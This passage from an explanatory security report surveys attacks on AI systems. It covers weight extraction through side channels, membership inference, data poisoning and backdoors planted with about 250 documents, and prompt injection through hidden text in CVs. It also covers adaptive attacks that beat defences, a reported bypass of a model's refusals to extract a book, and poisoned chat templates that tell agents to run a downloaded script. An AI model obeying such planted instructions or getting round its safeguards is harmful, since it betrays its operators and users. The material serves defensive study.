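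Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, reduced the number of traces by modelling the group of 32 threads that such a processor runs in parallel. They placed a probe over the exposed chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network. They chose the inputs to isolate one weight at a time. The paper gives two different average trace counts, 100,000 and 300,000.

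The researchers also tested the attack from a distance. An antenna one metre from a desktop graphics card, with glass in between, recorded 2 million traces while the card ran a language model with a billion weights. The researchers assumed that they knew seven weights in a group of eight, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth. The correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. This shows that the signal contains information about the weights, but the researchers do not consider the attack practical. Without the seven known weights, the search could grow to about 18 trillion combinations for every weight.

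Copying a whole network this way is much harder than copying one layer. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements. The attacker needed fewer than ten traces to recover a key from the standard cipher AES, but 5,000 to make a working copy of an eight-layer image network and 20,000 for an 11-layer one. For a 21-layer network, even 200,000 were not enough. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than 10 million traces. That figure is not directly comparable with the *Kraken* result, because the two experiments used different networks and number formats.

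The attack is harder on deeper networks because data vary less as they pass through the layers, leaving the attacker fewer differences to exploit. Rounding also makes the attack harder. In a common 16-bit format, the next number after 8 is about 8.008. Adding either 0.001 or 0.003 to 8 therefore gives 8, so an attacker who measures the sum cannot tell which number was added.

These attacks mainly threaten models inside cameras, vehicles and other products that a buyer can take apart. The CV tool runs in a data centre, where someone who could hold a probe over the chip might well have an easier way to get the weights file. RAND calls for protection against electromagnetic eavesdropping only from SL4 upward.

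### What encrypted traffic gives away

Timing and traffic size are more relevant to an online service, though they usually expose users' conversations rather than weights. Many services use a small model to draft several tokens, which the main model accepts or rejects. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) explains that predictable text is accepted more often and therefore arrives faster, so the delay reveals something about the content.

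Encryption hides the words in a message but not its length. When a chatbot sends its answer a few tokens at a time, someone watching the network can record the size and timing of each packet. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used these patterns to detect whether a user had asked about the legality of money laundering. They trained classifiers on 100 phrasings of the question and up to 11,716 unrelated questions for each of 28 models. The attacker only needed to see the encrypted traffic, as an internet provider can.

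For 17 of the models, they project that an observer could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on the target topic. The data are too limited to support this projection, because a test on fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, only one flag in six would be correct.

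OpenAI and Microsoft now add random padding to streamed answers. In a test on one Microsoft-hosted model, padding reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% is perfect detection. Sending several tokens at once and injecting fake packets also helped, but neither eliminated the signal. The CV tool could send each score and justification in a single message. An observer would still see the total length, but not the sequence of packets that this attack uses.

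### Three attacks on one medical record

A model can also reveal the data that it learned from. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model on patient notes to suggest doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. One note states a woman's name, age, weight, daily dose and a genetic variant that affects how she responds to the drug. Three attacks could expose different things about her:

- **Membership inference** asks whether the hospital trained the model on her note. The attacker already has the note, or something close to it. If every patient in the training data had suffered a stroke, the answer reveals that she had one too.
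- **Model inversion** infers a missing detail. The attacker knows her age, weight and dose, and uses the model to work out her genetic variant. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) demonstrated this with a warfarin model in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*.
- **Verbatim extraction** makes the model reproduce the note. The attacker may begin with only her name, or with nothing, and obtains text that the hospital never meant to publish.

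Inversion can work on a patient whose note was never in the training data, because the model has learned the general relationship between dose and genes. Extraction works only if the model has memorised the text. Extraction is also the easiest attack to misjudge, because a language model can invent a plausible note. The attacker needs some way to check whether the note came from the training data.

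### How to measure membership inference

Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they trained on, so a simple attack measures how well the hospital's model predicts the woman's note. But common phrases are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them. Stronger attacks therefore also train reference models, some with the note and some without, and check which group the hospital's model resembles.

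Average accuracy is a poor measure of an attack's danger. In a test on 10,000 notes from the training data and 10,000 others, one attack might identify 100 of the training notes with certainty and guess the rest, while another does very slightly better than guessing on every note. Both can have an accuracy of 50.25%, but only the first shows with confidence that a particular person's note was in the training data.

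*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends reporting an attack's true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of training notes that the attack flags as training data, and the false-positive rate is the share of other notes that it flags. With random guessing, the two rates are equal.

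A false-positive rate that sounds low can still be too high if few of the candidates were in the training data. Suppose the training data included 1,000 of a million patients, and an attack with a true-positive rate of 1% correctly flags 10 of them. It also wrongly flags 999 other patients if its false-positive rate is 0.1%, or about 10 if that rate is 0.001%.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that many membership inference attacks do little better than chance on large language models with up to 12 billion weights. They attributed this partly to the size of the training sets and the small number of times a model sees each text.

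Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger attack that uses reference models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The attack beat guessing, but in practical settings it had less than a 70% chance of ranking a random training text above a random text from outside the training set, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of its decisions about individual texts were so unstable that they were no better than a coin toss. These results are reassuring for a single web page in a huge training set, but less so for the hospital's model or the CV tool, because fine-tuning may pass over a few thousand documents several times.

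### Where models reproduce their training data

Particular texts can be extracted from a model even when membership inference works poorly on average. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, found that the largest models they tested had not memorised most books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including the first Harry Potter novel.

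Commercial safeguards do not reliably prevent models from reproducing their training data. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got around Claude 3.7 Sonnet's refusals and recovered about 96% of one book nearly word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 77% of a Harry Potter novel without a workaround, whereas GPT-4.1 reproduced only about 4% before refusing to continue.

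Famous books appear on the internet many times, both in full and in quotations, so they are much easier to memorise than a medical note that appears once. The hospital could reduce the risk by removing names and duplicate notes before training, but a note with an unusual combination of details may still identify the patient without her name.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let *D* be the hospital's data with the woman's note and *D*′ the same data without it. A randomised training procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set *S* of possible resulting models,

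Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities can differ, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Ignoring δ, including her note can make any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely if ε is 0.1, 2.7 times if ε is 1, and almost 3,000 times if ε is 8.

The same inequality limits membership inference. If an attack wrongly flags 0.1% of notes outside the training set, it can correctly flag at most about 0.27% of training notes when ε is 1, and 0.74% when ε is 2. When ε is 8, the formula gives 298%, which sets no limit because the rate can't exceed 100%. A large ε may still make attacks harder in practice, but the inequality no longer guarantees it.

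The usual method limits how much each example can change the weights at every training step, then adds random noise. The noise hides individual notes, but the model also learns less from them, especially about rare cases. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with a billion weights, has an ε of at most 2. Google judged that it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

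VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person. If the woman's history filled ten sequences, her ε could be as high as 20, which allows a factor of almost 500 million. To protect each patient, a hospital would have to count all of that patient's notes as one record, which requires more noise for the same ε.

In medicine, lost accuracy can cause physical harm. When Fredrikson and colleagues added enough noise to their warfarin dosing model to stop inversion attacks, poorly chosen doses raised the risk of strokes, bleeding and death in simulated clinical trials. Restricting who can query such a model may be safer than adding that much noise.

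## Attacks through data: poisoned training sets, crafted inputs and hidden instructions

An attacker can also put data into a model instead of getting data out of it. Data poisoning changes what the model learns during training. Evasion uses a crafted input to exploit what a trained model has learned. Prompt injection also targets a trained model, but it exploits the mixing of instructions and data in a single text.

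In the CV tool, the dishonest recruiter commits data poisoning by tampering with the fine-tuning data. An applicant who exploits the bonus for capital letters carries out an evasion attack, and one who asks for full marks in white type carries out a prompt injection.

| Attack | Do the weights change? | What removes the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Yes | Retraining without the poisoned data |
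| Evasion | No | Rejecting the input, or retraining the model so that the trick stops working |
| Prompt injection | No | Removing the hidden text before the model reads it |

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act names poisoning and evasion but not prompt injection. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, prEN 18282, suggests that prompt injection can count as evasion. It defines model evasion to cover any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs, which includes a hidden paragraph of instructions that raises one applicant's score. The draft's definition of an adversarial example fits such a paragraph poorly, because it describes an input with a small perturbation.

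### A poisoned page in a retrieval store

Poisoning and prompt injection are hardest to distinguish in a retrieval store, such as the database from which the CV tool fetches each employer's hiring criteria. An intruder could add a page falsely stating that the warehouse requires a licence that few applicants hold, or one containing an instruction to give a score of 95 to everyone from a certain recruitment agency.

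The draft standard counts both versions as data poisoning. It defines the term as manipulating a model's training data, but includes data used in retrieval or during inference, when the model is in ordinary use. It separately defines indirect prompt injection as embedding instructions in data that a system later processes, such as retrieved information. The page about the agency therefore meets both definitions.

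This is an awkward use of "poisoning", because the tool never trains on the hiring criteria. Once the company deletes the false page, the next CV gets the right score, whereas deleting a dishonestly scored CV from the training set changes nothing until the company retrains the model. Searching the training data would not uncover the false page.

The wide definition does have the advantage of covering this attack, which neither prompt injection nor evasion describes well. The page about the licence contains no instruction, and the model correctly applies the criteria it received. The page can also poison later training. If the company trains next year's version on this year's scores, including the distorted ones, deleting the page no longer helps.

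### How few documents can plant a backdoor

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens. Researchers used to measure poisoning by the percentage of training data that an attacker controls, which made large models look safer. If an attacker needed 0.1% of that training set, they would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of typical length for these experiments. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others.

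They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

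Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To detect the backdoor, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant that the text had noticeably deteriorated. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

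Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. Collecting more honest scores may therefore not protect the CV company from a dishonest recruiter.

Supplying 250 documents is not difficult for someone who can publish on the web. Earlier research that Souly and colleagues cite estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of a widely used open training set.

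The experiment's main backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is far from a useful attack. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. They also made a 6.9-billion-weight model switch from English to German, but a backdoor that marks down graduates of one college only when a certain phrase appears in the job description would be more complex and may need more examples. They did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The largest model they tested was also much smaller than today's leading ones, so it is an extrapolation to assume that the same number of examples would work on those.

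### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to answer only in German, and then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, which contained no German words, and the copy never answered in German. When they repeated the fine-tuning with 100,000 extra lists, which the model had written without the German instruction for users with other names or no name, the copy gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

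Number lists can carry such a habit because a model trained on the output of an identical model may pick up traits that are not visible in that output. The longer training did not cause the change. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Suppose the task of continuing a list is a strong feature with a value of 3, and the name Michael is a weak one with a value of 1. Training must find weights *a* and *b* such that 3*a* + *b* = 1, where 1 stands for the German habit, and it favors small weights. The smallest solution is *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1. The task then accounts for 0.9 of the habit and the name for only 0.1, so mentioning Michael in an ordinary question has little effect.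 Adding clean lists, which lack the name, adds the condition 3*a* = 0. Then *a* must be 0 and *b* must be 1, so the habit depends entirely on the name.

The effect also appears without number lists or a shared model. The researchers trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits with a white patch in the corner, all falsely labelled 7, along with correctly labelled examples of other digits. When those other digits carried a patch, the classifier mistook 9.8% of them for a 7. The rate rose to 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images, without patches, of the kinds of digit that had been mislabelled.

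This makes it less reliable for a company that buys training data to test each new batch separately. The CV company might fine-tune a trial model on a new batch of scored CVs, find nothing odd, and mix the batch with its own data, but the trial could miss a backdoor that appears only when a model is trained on the mixture. Testing the model after training on the full mixture is safer, though the company would still need to include the trigger in its tests.

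The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format. Unrelated data weakened it, and it required a minimum number of poisoned examples, so the result does not mean that clean data generally helps attackers. Souly and colleagues saw little effect from extra clean data during fine-tuning, perhaps because their training sets already contained as many harmful requests without the trigger as with it, which would have supplied the contrast from the start.

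### Poisoned models and the search for backdoors

In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates a pre-trained component before someone builds it into a system. For example, an attacker could take over a developer's account on a model hub and replace the CV tool's base model. The attacker can train the replacement privately on any amount of poisoned data, without having to get 250 documents into someone else's training set, and can check that the backdoor works and that the model still does well on public tests. The replacement file may also contain malicious code, which is a separate problem.

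An attack that is data poisoning for one company can look like model poisoning to another company that uses its model. If a stranger's web pages plant a backdoor in the base model during its original training, the developer is a victim of data poisoning. The CV company then downloads a model with a backdoor, although nobody tampered with the model directly. For the CV company, this is much the same as downloading a model that someone did tamper with, since it can't inspect the original training data in either case.

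Its own fine-tuning might weaken the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training their German-switching models on clean data, the backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Evidence on longer and more realistic training is inconclusive. They cite one study in which gibberish backdoors survived later training in models of up to 7 billion weights. In another study they cite, backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but the researchers had not inserted them during pretraining.

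A defender can look for a backdoor in the data, in the model's behaviour or in its internal activity. Filtering the data works best against crude poison such as random tokens, and less well against poison that looks normal, as the number lists did. Souly and colleagues point to an attack that teaches a model a response that never appears in its training data.

Testing a model's behaviour for a backdoor means searching for the trigger that activates it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 possible three-token triggers, which would take about 32 years to try at a million a second. Practical detectors therefore use the model's weights to guide the search, or look for unusual internal activity. They can find some backdoors, but a clean result is weak evidence that a model has none, especially since some backdoors can't be found by any efficient test. *The Attacker Moves Second*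 (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also lists backdoor defences among those that later attacks have repeatedly broken.

Defenders have an advantage because, as Souly and colleagues note, the attacker must commit to the poisoned data first and the defender can then adapt the inspection. This only helps a company that keeps its training data and records where each part came from. The CV company can do that for its scored CVs but not for the data used to train its base model.

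### Evasion in a linear model

A linear model shows most clearly why small changes to an input can have a large effect. Suppose an older version of the CV tool turns each CV into 1,000 numbers *x*₁ to *x*₁₀₀₀ and computes a weighted total:

score = *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

An attacker who may change each number by at most 0.01 raises it where the weight is positive and lowers it where the weight is negative. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction. If the average absolute weight is 0.5, the score moves by

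0.01 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 5

If the tool converts its score to a probability as logistic regression does, a score of −2 means a 12% chance that the applicant is suitable and a score of 3 means 95%, though no single input number has changed enough for anyone to notice.

Random disturbances of the same size move the score far less. If every weight has size 0.5 and the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.16. Testing with random noise would therefore make the system look about thirty times as stable as it is against an attacker. This is one reason resilience to faults under paragraph 4 of Article 15 is poor evidence of resilience to attackers under paragraph 5.

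The number of inputs matters as much as the size of the changes. With only ten inputs, the attacker could move the score by 0.05. An image has thousands or millions of inputs, so changes too small to see can move the score much further. Many deep networks, though nonlinear overall, respond almost linearly to small changes. The attacker calculates how the output responds to each input and uses these slopes in place of the weights.

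Text is harder to attack this way because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount such as 0.01. Nasr and colleagues explain that the attacker must choose among a vast number of separate wordings, and that small changes can have large and unpredictable effects. One well-known automated method needs 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to optimise 20 tokens. Human attackers often do better by trial and error. Applicants can practise on the CV tool's open-weight base model, even though they can't see the tool's scores.

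### Adversarial training and certified bounds

Adversarial training aims to make a model withstand such changes. At every training step, the program searches for the permitted change that most increases the current model's error, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer even to the altered example. In the linear case, the worst change always moves the score by 0.01 times the sum of the absolute weights, so the training favours smaller weights. If it reduces their average size from 0.5 to 0.1, the attacker can move the score by only 1 instead of 5. The model usually loses some accuracy on unaltered CVs, because many small clues that helped it assess them now count for less.

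Training a model to resist attacks has to include a search for new attacks as training proceeds. Nasr and colleagues report that training against a fixed set of attacks fails once attackers change their methods, whereas training against freshly optimised attacks has produced meaningful robustness, at least against attacks of the same kind. Attacks from a fixed benchmark succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a language model trained to resist prompt injection, while attacks designed to beat it succeeded 96% of the time.

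Developers have since moved towards using automated attackers that learn. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one that the company trained through self-play and uses to make its models more robust. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had already saturated the usual robustness tests, so those tests were no longer very informative.

A certified bound is stronger than a test because it rules out every attack of a defined kind, including ones nobody has invented yet. The bound is simple to calculate for the linear tool. Changes of up to 0.01 per input can move the score by at most 5, so a CV that scores 6 above the cut-off is safe from all such changes, while one that scores only 3 above it is not.

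Deep networks need more complex methods. In randomised smoothing, the application adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and at least 90% of noisy copies of a CV come out as "suitable". A theorem then guarantees that the smoothed answer stays the same for any change with a length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) below about 0.64. Changing each of 1,000 input values by 0.01 gives a length of 0.32, which the guarantee covers. But the application may have to run the model thousands of times for one CV, and the noise can lower its accuracy.

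Neither method transfers easily to a written CV. Changing "has a forklift licence" to "has no forklift licence" replaces one short word and should change the score, while a reworded paragraph may differ in every word and deserve the same score. A provider can certify a model against small numerical changes, but nobody has defined "small" for text in a way that matches what an honest recruiter would ignore.

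### Why the model has no reliable boundary

Prompt injection requires only plain language, not precise changes. The draft standard distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker gives instructions to the system, from indirect injection, in which the attacker hides them in data that the system will process later. A recruiter typing into the CV tool could attempt direct injection, and an applicant could attempt indirect injection by hiding instructions in a document.

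*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses a CV-screening system as an example and compares prompt injection with the older problem of SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field such as a surname, and a carelessly written program passes them to the database as part of its own command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the surname separately so that the database engine never runs the surname as a command.

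A language model has no equivalent, because it receives the CV and the provider's instructions in the same text, and any part of that text can influence the answer. The system prompt usually has more influence than a sentence in a CV because developers train models to favour it, but this learned tendency can fail on unfamiliar wording. Marking the CV with special delimiters has the same weakness, because the delimiters are also tokens and the model has only learned to treat the text between them differently.

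A filter that blocks known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is weaker still, because an attacker can rephrase the request in many ways. Some injections do not resemble commands. For example, a CV might state that company policy guarantees an interview to internal applicants. The model could detect this attack only if it had access to the company's real policy.

David C therefore expects that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Developers could still make attacks succeed much less often, but a low success rate comes from training and testing, not from a rule that the software enforces.

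### What limiting permissions achieves

If the model can't be relied on to ignore hidden instructions, the company can limit what happens when it follows them. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone without the model's privileges can trick it into using them on their behalf. He recommends safeguards in ordinary software, which apply the same rule however persuasive the text is.

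Suppose the company lets the CV tool look up earlier applicants and email interview invitations. A hidden instruction could then make it send other people's documents to an outside address. The company can prevent this by having a conventional program send the emails, only to the address in the applicant's file and only after a recruiter clicks a button. It can also give the model access to only one CV at a time, so that an applicant's hidden text can't lower a rival's score or reveal a rival's address, although the model is no harder to fool.

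David C also recommends a simple rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule works well for email and database access. Applied strictly to the CV tool, however, it would forbid the tool's central function of scoring applicants, because the model sets the score after reading the applicant's text, and no applicant has the right to set their own score.

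Permissions therefore protect the rest of the system but not the score. The company can add checks that do not depend on the model following instructions. For example, it could compare the text in the PDF file with the text visible on the rendered page, which would expose white text. This check would miss a false statement about company policy that is visible on the page. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use of a language model. For the CV tool, that is an argument against letting the score reject or shortlist anyone without a human reader.

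### Attackers who adapt

Many published defences fail against attacks designed specifically to defeat them. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get prohibited answers from a model. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. The researchers used automated methods that revise each attempt based on the last result, and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

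Defences with very different designs failed. Against defences that repeat the user's request or mark the trusted text, the attack success rate rose from about 1% with fixed attacks to over 95% with adaptive ones. Most separate detectors that screen the input failed more than 90% of the time, and the best failed 71% of the time. A defence called MELON runs the model a second time with a different, hidden request and checks whether it takes the same actions. Attackers beat it in 76% of cases without knowing how it worked, and in 95% when they knew.

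On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. Anthropic also finds that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attacks. A provider that tests its product only with software will probably miss some attacks that people could find.

These percentages are not forecasts for a deployed product, because the attackers had ample computing power and many attempts, and in the tests of detectors they could see the detector's confidence score. An applicant who submits one CV and never learns the result is in a much weaker position. Security tests can still reasonably assume a strong attacker, because a determined one may find a way to practise, and a successful text can spread to people with no skill. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors worthwhile against unsophisticated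 attacks, as one part of a wider defence.

### The latest success rates

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants had to make an AI agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in its final answer. All the models were vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer.

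Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But the rates may be too low in other respects. They average over beginners and experts, and they count every attempt, though participants submitted only a quarter of their attempts for judging. Of those submitted, 12.8% succeeded. Participants also had to conceal their attacks, which made the task harder. An attacker on the CV tool has to do almost nothing to conceal one, since the recruiter mainly sees a number.

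Newer models resist prompt injection better, but the figures depend heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures for later models on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan.

| Model and setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
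|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, constrained coding | 0% | 0% across 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | No figure | 57.1% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Muse Spark, Gray Swan benchmark | No figure | 16.5% within 15 |
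| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | No figure | 20.0% within 15 |

If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The actual figure of 78.6% suggests that nearly all attempts fail in some scenarios, while in others an attack succeeds within a few attempts. An average can therefore hide a particular task on which a model is easy to attack.

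Results for a single model can vary widely between tests. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, but as a browser agent without safeguards, the model followed the attacker 31.5% of the time, according to VentureBeat. Safeguards in the software around the model cut that rate to 0.5%. The CV company runs an open-weight model itself, so it would have to supply its own safeguards.

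In July 2026, Opus 5 as a browser agent withstood every attack in 129 scenarios, an improvement on Opus 4.8's raw rate. If the scenarios were a random sample, the result would still be compatible with a weakness in up to about 2.3% of similar ones, and attackers don't choose scenarios at random.

Other testers still find successful attacks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services and so has an interest in such findings, but they fit the pattern that new kinds of task expose new weaknesses. Gray Swan keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private, so that models are less likely to score well merely because they saw the items in training.

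A low average success rate is less reassuring when thousands of strangers use the screening tool. If 500 applicants each invent their own hidden text and 0.2% of such texts work, about one applicant gains an unfair place. If that applicant posts the text online, the other 499 can copy it, and the benchmark average no longer reflects their chances.

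## Model files and loading software that carry hostile code

A hostile model file can take over the computer that scores CVs, not just change a score as hidden text in a CV can. Some model files contain a program that runs as soon as software loads them, before the model processes any CVs. Unlike a backdoor in the weights, which affects only the model's answers, this program usually has the same permissions as the loading software. On the CV company's server, it could read every applicant's documents, copy passwords for other systems or raise the cut-off.

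### How loading a model can start a program

Python, the language of most AI software, has a built-in format called pickle for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, such as "make a list" and "add the number 0.31". Some data are too complicated to rebuild with such simple steps, so the format also has an instruction that calls a named function. A legitimate file might use it to arrange weights into rows and columns, but an attacker can use it to run commands on the computer. The loader carries out the instructions in order, so the commands run before the model is available to inspect.

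PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, has long saved weights in pickle files. Since version 2.6, its default setting has refused any function call not on a short list of safe ones. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that this default blocks the hostile pickle files in a recent case. Users who run older versions or turn the setting off remain exposed.

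A publisher can also include code openly. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models, contains the code for common model designs. A model with a new design needs its own code, which the publisher puts in the model's repository (its public folder on Hugging Face's model hub). The library is supposed to run this code only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. Developers who turn it on without reading the code risk running hostile code.

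Configuration files can also cause hostile code to run. They mostly list facts such as the number of layers, but some fields name the code that the library should use. If the library follows such a field to a repository that an attacker controls, that one line is enough to run the attacker's code.

The least familiar risk is the chat template, a small program in a language called Jinja that joins the system prompt and the user's messages into one text and marks where each begins. If the software runs it without restrictions, a hostile template can reach the operating system. Transformers restricts its templates, but ThreatRoundup notes that some servers do not.

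Even a restricted template can add sentences that the user never sees. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes templates that, when a trigger phrase appeared, inserted a false system instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The templates themselves did nothing that the restrictions forbid.

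### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

The safetensors format stores a model's weights without any instructions. The file begins with a list of the name, shape and position of each tensor (block of numbers), and the numbers follow. Since the format has no way to call a function, an attacker can't use it to run code as they can with a pickle file. Düzgün adds that the loader rejects a file unless the listed tensors fill it exactly, so an attacker can't append a program to the end.

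GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, lacks that last protection. Its loaders read the tensors and ignore anything after them. An attacker appended a Windows program for controlling the victim's computer remotely to two models that Düzgün calls Mir2k. The attacker later changed the chat templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command that unpacked and started the program. Loading the models did not run the program, but a user who copied the command would have run it.

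Safetensors covers only the weights. The configuration, chat template and any Python code are usually in separate files, which the format does not make safe. The format also doesn't detect backdoors in the weights. If the CV company accepts only safetensors, it can rule out hostile pickles, but it still has to inspect the other files in the folder.

### Trust checks in the wrong place

In 2026, researchers found several ways around the `trust_remote_code` option in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Zaban and Shani (2026) explain in *FaceHugger* that the loading function first downloaded the configuration and checked whether it called for custom code. It then downloaded the other files, read the configuration again and loaded whatever code it found. Custom code could therefore run without permission if the check missed it but the loader found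 it.

The public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaws under three numbers, with severity scores out of 10.

| Entry | Severity | How custom code escaped the check |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | 8.8 | The check and the loader used different rules to recognise custom code, so a file with a particular name passed the check and then ran |
| CVE-2026-45804 | 7.5 | Someone who controlled the repository could change the configuration between the check and the second download |
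| CVE-2026-44513 | 8.8 | The code came from a different repository from the model, or the model came from a local folder, so the check examined the wrong files or never ran |

To exploit CVE-2026-45804, an attacker has to change the model's configuration between the two downloads, a gap of about 0.3 seconds in Zaban and Shani's tests. If 10,000 people a day download a popular model for the first time, one person starts every 8.6 seconds on average. Each change affects only people who are in the gap at that moment, so the attacker would need about 29 changes to catch one person. The attacker would also have to undo each change immediately, because the check would stop anyone who started a download afterwards.

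All three flaws arose because the check was part of the download step, as GCVE's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) explains. Some ways of loading a model skipped that step. Diffusers 0.38.0 fixed this by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code. Zaban and Shani instead trace all the flaws to the time between the check and the use of the files. That describes CVE-2026-45804 well, but the other two would work even if no time passed.

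CVE-2026-4372 was a flaw in Transformers that let an attacker run code on a user's machine. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the attacker only had to put the name of their own repository in one field of the configuration. The standard loading command then downloaded code from that repository and ran it with all the user's permissions, so the attack didn't depend on timing. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reports that this happened even with `trust_remote_code` switched off. Version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw.

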